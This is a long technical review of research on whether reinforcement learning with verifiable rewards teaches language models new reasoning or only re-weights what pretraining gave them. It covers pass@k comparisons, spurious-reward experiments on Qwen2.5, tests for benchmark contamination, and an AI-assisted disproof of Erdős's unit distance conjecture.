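A better-prepared model can gain less from reinforcement learning because it has less left to learn. In an invented example, reinforcement learning raises one model's score from 10% to 32% and a better-prepared model's from 60% to 70%. The second gain is less than half the size, but in both cases training removes about a quarter of the remaining failures (22 of 90 points and 10 of 40). If knowledge were crowding out reasoning, more preparation should at some point lower a model's final score, but Zhang and colleagues found no such reversal.

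The practice claim may still be partly right here. As preparation improves, the model solves more of the 11-to-14-operation problems on every attempt, and a group of attempts that are all correct gives no training signal. But the model solves these problems by a method that also works on new ones, so losing the practice does little harm, and a developer could switch to harder problems.

The experiment cannot show whether memorized answers crowd out reasoning, because more exposure meant more varied problems, not more repetitions of the same ones. To test for crowding out, researchers would have to repeat the solutions to some of the reinforcement-learning problems many times in pretraining, while keeping the amount of general practice equal. The result is also weak evidence for or against the capacity claim, since this model had almost no facts to store.

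### Methods and answers in real pretraining text

Ordinary pretraining text contains both methods and answers. Ruis and colleagues found that models solving simple mathematical problems relied mainly on documents showing a method. A document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential for 7.4% of these problems with the smaller model and for none with the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents outside the top 500 contained answers to individual steps.

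Code was especially influential. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, appeared near the top of the influence ranking about ten times as often as expected by chance. Per unit of text the model produced, each document had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers. This is consistent with the model combining many examples of a method rather than relying on one source.

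The study's main weakness is that it could examine only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. The models may have relied on a few rare documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the top documents were plainly relevant and a model would hardly need rare sources to subtract and multiply small numbers. They also left supervised fine-tuning out of the analysis, and they accept that a model can recall contaminated data it has seen often enough.

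Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis on newer models. Two later papers examine the same idea by training models on procedures and measuring the effect. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of data generated by simple algorithms improve particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on such data before ordinary pretraining and found that they then learned better from language, code and mathematics.

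Abstract data of this kind contains almost no facts about the world, so these results fit Karpathy's view as well as his opponents'. He too wants to keep the procedures that pretraining develops. They disagree about whether reasoning also needs the rest of what a model stores.

### A proof that no text contained

A mathematical result from May 2026 bears on both points. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. This exponent falls toward 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement does too. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, for some fixed ε > 0.

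*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof and traces the mathematics behind it. Erdős's grid has many unit distances because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all of these into unit distances. Erdős used numbers that are sums of two squares in many more ways.

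Grid points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with a sequence of larger ones, called number fields, and projected their points onto the plane. Most of the tools already existed. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields with the required properties, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a counting argument much like the one in the proof. The new step was to keep the set of prime numbers fixed while letting the degree of the field, a measure of its complexity, grow without limit.

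Will Sawin, a coauthor of the paper, explains that people might have missed this because the natural version of the method gives Erdős's bound again with any single field, so there was no sign that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another coauthor, had looked for a counterexample himself and thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea daunting.

The result refutes the claim that such models only recall, because there was no answer to recall. If anything, the literature favored the wrong answer, since most experts believed the conjecture. A model that only repeated their opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture, but Arul Shankar, who studied the model's chain of thought, reports that a large majority of it went into trying to build a counterexample.

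It also seems unlikely that a model without much stored mathematics could have done this. Timothy Gowers credits AI's "encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics" with helping it find surprising connections. Thomas Bloom notes that a human would have needed, among other things, enough familiarity with class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the towers, to see that existing results would finish the argument. Even a model that could look these theorems up, as Karpathy might say his cognitive core would, would still seem to need a good deal of number theory to recognize that a theorem about towers of number fields might bear on points in a plane.

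The mathematicians disagree about how original the proof was. Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one together. Either way, the model's steps worked on a problem it had not seen solved. Wood also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI has offered false proofs, so the result is evidence of what a model can do, but not of how reliably it can do it.

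Reinforcement learning's contribution to the proof is unknown. OpenAI attributed the proof to a new general-purpose reasoning model, which it presumably trained with reinforcement learning, as it had o1. According to *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem* (2026), Lijie Chen used the model to produce the result, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified it. Alon and colleagues examined the finished model's work but had no base model to compare it with. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model how to carry out such a search. Or the base model may already have been able to produce the construction very rarely, and reinforcement learning only made it more likely.

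## The case that reinforcement learning only re-weights what the model can already do

Some researchers think reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing solutions more likely. If they are right, there is little new reasoning for memorized knowledge to crowd out. The practice claim is then much weaker, because extra practice would not have taught the model anything new. The reward claim could still be true, because training might make a model that can already recall and reason rely more on recall.

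### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both many attempts at each problem. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on GSM8K and MATH. The tests ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the hardest. They also tested programming and problems with images, but the starting models there had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

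The trained models did better on a single attempt. As the number of attempts (k) grew, the base models caught up, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

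Longer training increased the contrast. Over 450 steps on competition problems, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. But some trained models roughly tied with the base model at large k. Of the six training algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on new competition problems, and all six did so on MATH-500.

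They also used perplexity, which depends on the average log-probability per token, to measure how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more likely solutions. This check covered only two AIME problems, and an average can hide a decisive but improbable step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

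*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossing for Qwen3-14B. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem.

### What a crossing can mean

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Suppose training then raises the rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to 0.1%.

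| Attempts (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |

The curves cross because of problem B, so the interpretation depends on how the base model got B right 2% of the time. If it reasoned its way to the answer, training suppressed a useful ability. If it guessed or recalled the answer, training removed nothing that would help with a new problem.

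Guessing is a concern at these values of k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would be right at least once about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On the AIME, it had one for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that was unclear. Guessing is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the AIME check rests on very few problems.

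Even a solution that looks valid can be doubtful. Yue and colleagues print one as correct for a problem about what the residents of a town own. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but the errors canceled either by luck or because the model had some memory of the answer.

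Recall is harder to rule out than guessing. Yue and colleagues repeated the AIME test without the problems that looked guessable, which the model sometimes answered correctly without any working, but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same. However, the team kept problems that the model usually answered correctly without working, because these were probably easy. The model would also usually answer correctly without working if it had memorized the answer, so this filter removes lucky guesses but not recall.

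The programming results are better evidence for the re-weighting view. A wrong program rarely passes every test by accident, and one benchmark used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, so pretraining text probably contained few of the solutions. The starting models still caught up with the models trained by reinforcement learning when both were given many attempts per problem (large k).

### One pattern from pretraining takes over

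In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, at 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical text, so they knew what the models had been trained on before reinforcement learning. The text included up to three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in code, in different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose.

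Zhao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. A small model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end. The larger model settled on prose, even though that had been its rarest format at the start.

Reinforcement learning usually settled on the format that was most accurate at the start, as Chen, Li and Zou's analysis would predict. One small model began with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the number of copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format instead, although TinyGSM's was again more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy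 fell. The analysis does not predict this result, because TinyGSM's format had been earning more reward. Heavy repetition in pretraining can apparently make reinforcement learning amplify a pattern even when a better one is available.

In other runs, which pretrained small models on one, two, four or eight copies of TinyGSM, the model with eight copies gained the most from reinforcement learning and finished with the highest accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also saw gains in a model with only TinyGSM to draw on, and on tests that the reward training had not covered. Choosing among formats doesn't explain those gains.

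### Teaching functions and withholding their composition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that the curves converge because researchers test on problems the base model can already solve, where it has little incentive to learn anything new. They designed a task that pretraining could not have covered, using 25 string operations with meaningless names such as func_16. One operation removes adjacent duplicate letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit".

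The researchers first showed Llama 3.1 8B the definition of each function and collected its correct solutions. They then deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the solutions, which forced it to store every function in its weights. Next, they trained copies of this model on new problems, with the definitions still hidden, and tested them on functions not used in this later training.

| Later training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
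|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27–30% |

On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' results. With five functions, the lead widened from 4 points on a single attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning had only made the starting model's existing solutions more likely, extra attempts should have closed that lead.

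The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning on strings alone raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from 17% to 35% in a model that had already learned Countdown's basic skills. A model without those skills failed completely, so the stored knowledge was necessary here.

One weakness is that the initial fine-tuning used only single functions. Afterwards, the model's most common mistake on three-function problems was to ignore the nesting, even though the original Llama had presumably seen a lot of nested code. Reinforcement learning may partly have restored behavior that the narrow fine-tuning had suppressed. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* is less open to this objection, because its model learned only from an artificial system of symbol-rewriting rules, and the researchers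 fully controlled the pretraining data. There too, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Other experiments on composition gave mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning mostly could not combine them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that did not reward composition. But rewarding it is not always enough. The models in *Select and Improve* (2026) could do every part of a chain of calculations, yet gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts unless SFT had included some two-part chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports less than 3% accuracy when reinforcement learning started directly on chains of four string functions. After a warm-up on worked compositions,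 accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the model sometimes succeeds at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which their model could apparently solve occasionally, while the failed runs started with longer chains.

Recombination also seems to have a limit. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar features in unfamiliar ways, up from almost none, but it still solved almost none of those that required a different kind of solution.

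Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises per-step accuracy to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. One could call this re-weighting, since the model could already do every step, but it now solves a problem that was out of practical reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new solution paths in much this way.

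### Longer training and earlier fine-tuning

Another possible reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training runs were too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version so the model could keep changing. Average single-attempt accuracy improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

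Re-weighting could produce gains like these, so they don't settle the question. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and Yue and colleagues found that this kind of imitation of a stronger model, called distillation, does raise pass@k even at large k. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that prolonged training expanded what models can solve, but that progress stalled after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed. The team then sampled more answers per problem.

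It is also unclear whether a penalty for drifting preserves the range of problems a model can solve. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty kept pass@64 stable, but when Yue and colleagues added a penalty, pass@128 was much lower than without it.

Bansal and colleagues blame the SFT that usually comes before reinforcement learning. When they gave their 1-billion-parameter model SFT first, reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, both measures rose. They hypothesize that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning could only refine them.

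That can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' mathematics results, because those models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. One possible reason for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues tested only up to k = 32, and many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found occur at larger k. Another is that pretraining can have the same effect as SFT. Zhao and colleagues' models were pretrained on millions of solutions to GSM8K-style problems before reinforcement learning began, and Qwen's developers have not disclosed what their models were trained on.

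### Making the answer depend on the starting model

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on two properties of the starting model. One is its coverage of full solutions, which Qu estimates from pass@k at the largest k that compute allows, checking that a sample of the successful solutions is valid. The other is its mastery of atomic skills. To measure this, a researcher breaks a reference solution into steps, gives the model the situation before each step, and tells it which operation to perform. The model's score is its success rate on its weakest step, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

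| | Strong atomic skills | Weak atomic skills |
|---|---|---|
| **High coverage** | Amplification: reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more reliable | Mismatch: find out how the model is succeeding |
| **Low coverage** | Composition-limited: reinforcement learning may teach the model to combine skills, if it sometimes succeeds | Acquisition-limited: the model probably needs to learn the missing skills first |

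On this account, Yue and colleagues mostly studied amplification, while Yuan and colleagues studied a model limited by composition.

To explain a mismatch, which memorization might cause, Qu suggests reading the successful solutions. If they follow different steps from the reference solution, the researcher tested the wrong skills. If they follow the expected steps, the skill tests are probably faulty. If the reasoning doesn't support the answer, as when a model states the answer and then justifies it, the model probably relied on recall or another shortcut and will probably do badly on new problems.

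Qu's experiments with two operations on five-digit strings give some support to the framework. When Qwen3-1.7B had mastered both operations and seen 100 mixed examples, reinforcement learning raised its pass@64 from 18% to 48%. With 300 examples, pass@64 rose from 89% to 100%. The same training can therefore look like expansion or re-weighting, depending on where the model starts.

Qu also taught copies of the models only one of the operations. Reinforcement learning left their accuracy at zero, even when they had first trained on 100 mixed examples. When they had first trained on 300, it raised single-attempt accuracy to between 17% and 40%. Before reinforcement learning, the models trained on 300 examples could already solve a few mixed problems, but they scored 1% or less when asked to perform the other operation alone. They had learned that operation only as part of a sequence, so failing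 a test of a skill on its own does not prove that a model lacks it.

Qu concedes that the experiments do not show that measuring atomic skills improves predictions beyond measuring coverage. The boundaries between the regions are also arbitrary, and real mathematical problems can be broken into steps in many ways. Qu also did not plant memorized answers in any of the models, so nobody has yet shown that the mismatch region can be used to identify recall.

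## Whether reported gains came from leaked test answers

In 2025, researchers found that Qwen2.5 models could improve on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness. Others soon suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems in pretraining and that reinforcement learning had only brought out memorized answers. This matters beyond Qwen2.5 because much of the open research on RLVR relied on that model family and a few well-known tests.

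### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on competition problems with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. Besides the usual reward for correct answers, they tried spurious rewards, which are unrelated or opposed to correctness. One rewarded each answer by coin flip. Another rewarded the model's most common answer, using only problems where that answer was wrong. They also tried two weak rewards, one for agreeing with the model's most common answer, right or wrong, and one for putting any answer in a box.

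| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, from a starting score of 49.4% |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Coin-flip rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute, mostly stayed level or got worse with the spurious rewards.

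Shao and colleagues think the training brought out useful habits that Qwen2.5 had picked up in pretraining. Their main example is writing code. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 answers contained Python, although the model could not run the code and had to write the output itself. These answers were right 61% of the time, against 28% for answers in prose. With the spurious rewards, the share containing Python rose to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from prose to code.

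To test whether code contributed to the gain, the researchers made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code can't be the whole explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, also reports that a prompt unrelated to the problem raised the model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. This sensitivity to the prompt makes the score a poor baseline for measuring what training added.

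### Completing problems from their opening words

Wu and colleagues, who showed Qwen supplying the missing part of the 2²⁴ problem, ran the same test on six whole benchmarks. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem and counted how often it produced the remaining 40% word for word and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answer | Llama 3.1 8B, exact completion |
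|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, an easier contest than the AIME | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Qwen completed many of the older competition problems and almost none of the newer ones, so the older ones were very likely in its training text. On AIME 2024, it answered four of the 30 problems when given the full text and four when given only the first 40%.

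The test is stronger evidence that the model had memorized the questions than that it had memorized the answers, because a model could complete a question from memory and then work out the solution. But that alone may not explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. The model solved 72.2% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw them in full under the same settings. If it completed 54.6% of the questions and solved those at the same rate, it would get about 39% right, well below the 53.6% that Wu and colleagues observed. One would expect this gap if solutions had leaked along with questions, but it is only suggestive, because the familiar problems may have been easier than average and an inexact completion can still preserve the answer.

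Qwen2.5-Math was also trained on problems similar to the test problems, the milder condition that Nwadike and colleagues described. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that Qwen's technical report lists the MATH training problems among the model's data sources and acknowledges possible contamination because the MATH training and test problems are so similar.

The later Qwen3 models give similar results. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while its post-trained version completed only 7.4%. Post-training also teaches a model to answer a fragment instead of continuing it, so this drop doesn't show that post-training erased the memorized problems.

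### What the chat template concealed

Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that identifies it as a user's message. Base models have little or no training on these markers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it.

This difference is about as large as the gain from random rewards. Random rewards raised the score of Shao and colleagues' model by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below the base model's score without the template in Wu and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training several times, and their successful runs also settled at roughly 70%. Correct rewards raised the score of Shao and colleagues' model to 78.5%, about six points above the base model's score without the template. Shao's and Wu's teams used somewhat different test settings,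 so these comparisons are approximate.

So most of the gain from random rewards was probably a recovery from a bad starting format. Wu and colleagues attribute the recovery to recall of memorized answers. But the base model could already score 72.2% without the template, and it could have done so by recall, reasoning or both. This is strong evidence that random rewards taught the model little new, but it fits Shao and colleagues' explanation based on existing habits as well as the one based on leaked answers.

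### A test on generated arithmetic

To rule out recall, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 700 five-step expressions or 700 ten-step ones, and tested it on 300 others of the same length.

The answers have many decimal places, so a reward for an exact match would almost never arrive. They used a graded reward instead:

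r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. One of the five-step problems has an answer of about 8586.0004. An answer of 8586 scores 0.9998, and 8600 scores about 0.5. An exact-match rule would give both zero.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended with a higher score than the starting model's best of 16 answers. With random rewards, training was unstable. The small gains at five steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to learning the answer format, mostly disappeared at ten. When they inverted the reward, so that worse answers earned more, performance collapsed.

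These results count against the idea that a mathematically strong model will benefit from almost any reward on any mathematical task. They are weaker evidence that leaked answers caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two experiments differ in more than leakage. Long arithmetic doesn't require interpreting a problem or choosing a method. The training problems and the kind of reward also differed.

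Shao and colleagues' explanation also predicts little gain here. Writing Python helps a model set up a word problem, but it helps much less with a long calculation, where the only hard part is working out the output, which the model still has to do itself. A better control would use new competition problems similar in style and difficulty to those in MATH-500.

### How a coin flip could strengthen likely text

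Neither leaked answers nor a coding habit explains how a model can learn anything from random rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so a random reward raises an answer's probability as often as it lowers it, and these changes should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's usual 20% limit on changes to a token's probability in either direction. If the probability has risen past the upper limit, GRPO discards further upward pushes but still applies downward ones, so the average push is downward. If it has fallen below the lower limit, the average push is upward.

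In Wu and colleagues' first example, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can cross either one, so the two corrections roughly balance. In their second, a token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. It can fall below the lower limit and get an upward correction, but its probability can't reach 1.02, so it never gets the downward one. The same is true of any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Over many updates, random rewards should make likely tokens even more likely.

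They found that the numbers in the model's MATH-500 answers mostly had high probabilities before training, while the probabilities of those in ten-step calculations were much more spread out. They conclude that the bias strengthened memorized answers. However, the argument applies to anything the model is confident about, including the 4 in "2 + 2 = 4" and the first line of a Python program. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make this bias their main explanation and keep code as their example of what it amplifies. They also state that large gains on Qwen can occur without any genuine improvement in capability.

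Chen and colleagues dispute the whole mechanism. Using Shao and colleagues' settings except for the prompt, they found that the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to the limit. But the ordinary part has no consistent direction under random rewards, so this comparison is not decisive. In a random walk with steps of 17 and a steady drift of 1, the drift overtakes the typical random displacement after 289 steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300.

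Chen and colleagues' experiments are a more serious problem for the theory. When they removed the limit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved anyway, and some runs with the limit got worse. Shao and colleagues had reported no robust gain without the limit, although some of their runs without it did improve by chance. A third team, Oertell and colleagues, found no consistent gain from random rewards, but Chen and colleagues point out that this team used a learning rate one fifth as large, smaller batches and much shorter answers.

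### Random rewards on other models

Chen and colleagues also argue that leaked answers can't explain the gains, because other models benefit too. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. With random rewards and no limit on updates, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with the limit in place. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may have seen the same leaked problems, did not make similar gains.

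The Llama result shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but it is less clear whether it rules out leakage. Chen and colleagues describe Llama in one place as free of reported contamination, but elsewhere say that the distilled model's base and its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, both show contamination on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues' test found little sign of leakage in the base Llama, but the distilled model could have learned test problems from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Chen and colleagues' other example, QwQ-32B, isn't an independent case because it comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5.

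Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to models that are usually right. For a group of G answers, n of them correct, they calculate how much total advantage the correct answers lose when a coin flip sets the rewards. The expected loss, before dividing by the standard deviation, is n(G − n)/G. For 16 answers, this is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that the correct answers would get from accurate rewards, so on average the coin flip removes the entire useful signal, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why scores fluctuate less for accurate models, but it doesn't explain why scores rise, and no available account fully does.

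Experiments with random rewards can't test the reward claim directly, because recall and reasoning are equally likely to be rewarded. They do show that RLVR can change how a model uses its stored knowledge even when the reward doesn't favor the change.

### Signs of recall inside the trained model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on spurious rewards. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. During training on wrong answers, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, their leak-free control, the answers remained improbable. They conclude that the training built a shortcut from the question to the stored answer and made the model worse at general language modeling.

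They then looked for where in the model the shortcut was. They selected problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and labeled them as leaked. The trained model scored 98% on the leaked MATH-500 problems. Many researchers think a network stores most of its facts in its feed-forward parts. Restoring the original weights in those parts of layers 18 to 20, out of 28, lowered the score to 86%, while restoring them in layers 21 and 22 instead lowered it to 92%. On LiveMathBench problems that had also gone from wrong to right, accuracy stayed at 70% throughout.

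The base model scored 78% on the same MATH-500 problems, so restoring three layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. That 78% is odd, because the researchers had chosen problems that the base model got wrong. Their selection probably depended partly on luck or on test settings. Suppose a model solves every problem 70% of the time and training has no effect. If it makes one attempt before training and one after, 21% of the problems will go from wrong to right by chance (0.3 × 0.7), and the base model will score about 70% on those problems if it tries them again.

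A model can also go from wrong to right because it learned to solve the problem or to put its answer in the expected place, so the change isn't evidence of a leak. The label would mean more if Yan and colleagues had applied it only to problems that the model could also complete from a fragment.

The evidence that MinervaMath leaked is mixed. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply with spurious rewards. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the 272 problems, it completed only one, and it completed none from the first 40%. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered the trained model's score on the supposedly leaked MinervaMath problems by 16 points, a larger drop than on MATH-500. Either MinervaMath leaked in a form that the completion test misses, or these layers do something besides recalling leaked answers.

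The LiveMathBench control also gave mixed results. Restoring layers left accuracy steady on problems the model had answered wrong before training and right after it, but had more effect on problems it had answered correctly both times. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two sets of problems. If the layers held only leaked answers, though, restoring them shouldn't have affected either set.

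### An audit that intervenes only on suspect problems

Yan and colleagues' most selective test uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the network's activity at layer 19 whether a problem belongs to the leaked group. The test halves the activity of 50 neurons in that layer while the model answers, but only if the probe's estimate passes a strict threshold. If the model then fails a problem it otherwise solves, its success presumably depended on the shortcut.

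The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning, and the model then failed on 19 of the 128. On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, the probe flagged nothing and scores stayed the same. On a sample of 100 problems from another recent benchmark, it flagged three and the score fell by one point.

The 19 failures are reasonable evidence that some of the gains depended on this part of the network. But they are a minority even of the flagged problems, and the other 109 of the 128 successes remained. Some of those 109 may still rely on recall, since Yan and colleagues think the answers are partly stored in other layers.

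The unchanged scores on the newer tests, AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, are less informative. The probe flagged none of their problems, so the treatment never altered the model while it was solving them. To find out whether the treatment leaves reasoning intact, researchers would need to apply it to new problems regardless of what the probe finds. The probe may also respond partly to the style or difficulty of MATH-500 problems, in which case it would flag nothing on other benchmarks even if it could not detect leaks.

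### Fresh problems, changed numbers and paraphrases

Each of the common tests for recall has at least one other explanation for a positive result.

| Test | Result that suggests recall | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a cut-off problem | The model supplies a long missing part exactly | The question leaked, but the model worked out the answer |
| Use problems written after pretraining | Accuracy is much lower than on old problems | The new problems are harder |
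| Change the numbers | Accuracy falls | The new calculation is harder |
| Paraphrase the problem | Accuracy falls although the mathematics is the same | The new wording is less clear |
| Ask for an answer without working | The answer is correct | The model computed it silently |

Shao and colleagues' AIME results allow a nearly fair comparison of old and fresh problems, because the 2024 and 2025 contests have the same format. On AIME 2024, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had partly memorized, random and wrong rewards each raised the score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended, weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. This is what one would expect if leaks had inflated the gains. But each contest has only 30 problems, so the difference between a gain of 10.2 points and one of 4.5 is less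 than two problems.

Wu and colleagues' figures show how unreliable such small tests can be. Averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the chat template scored 18.3% on the leaked AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025. When it answered each problem only once, it scored 13.3% and 16.7%, which on their own would seem to rule out any benefit from leakage.

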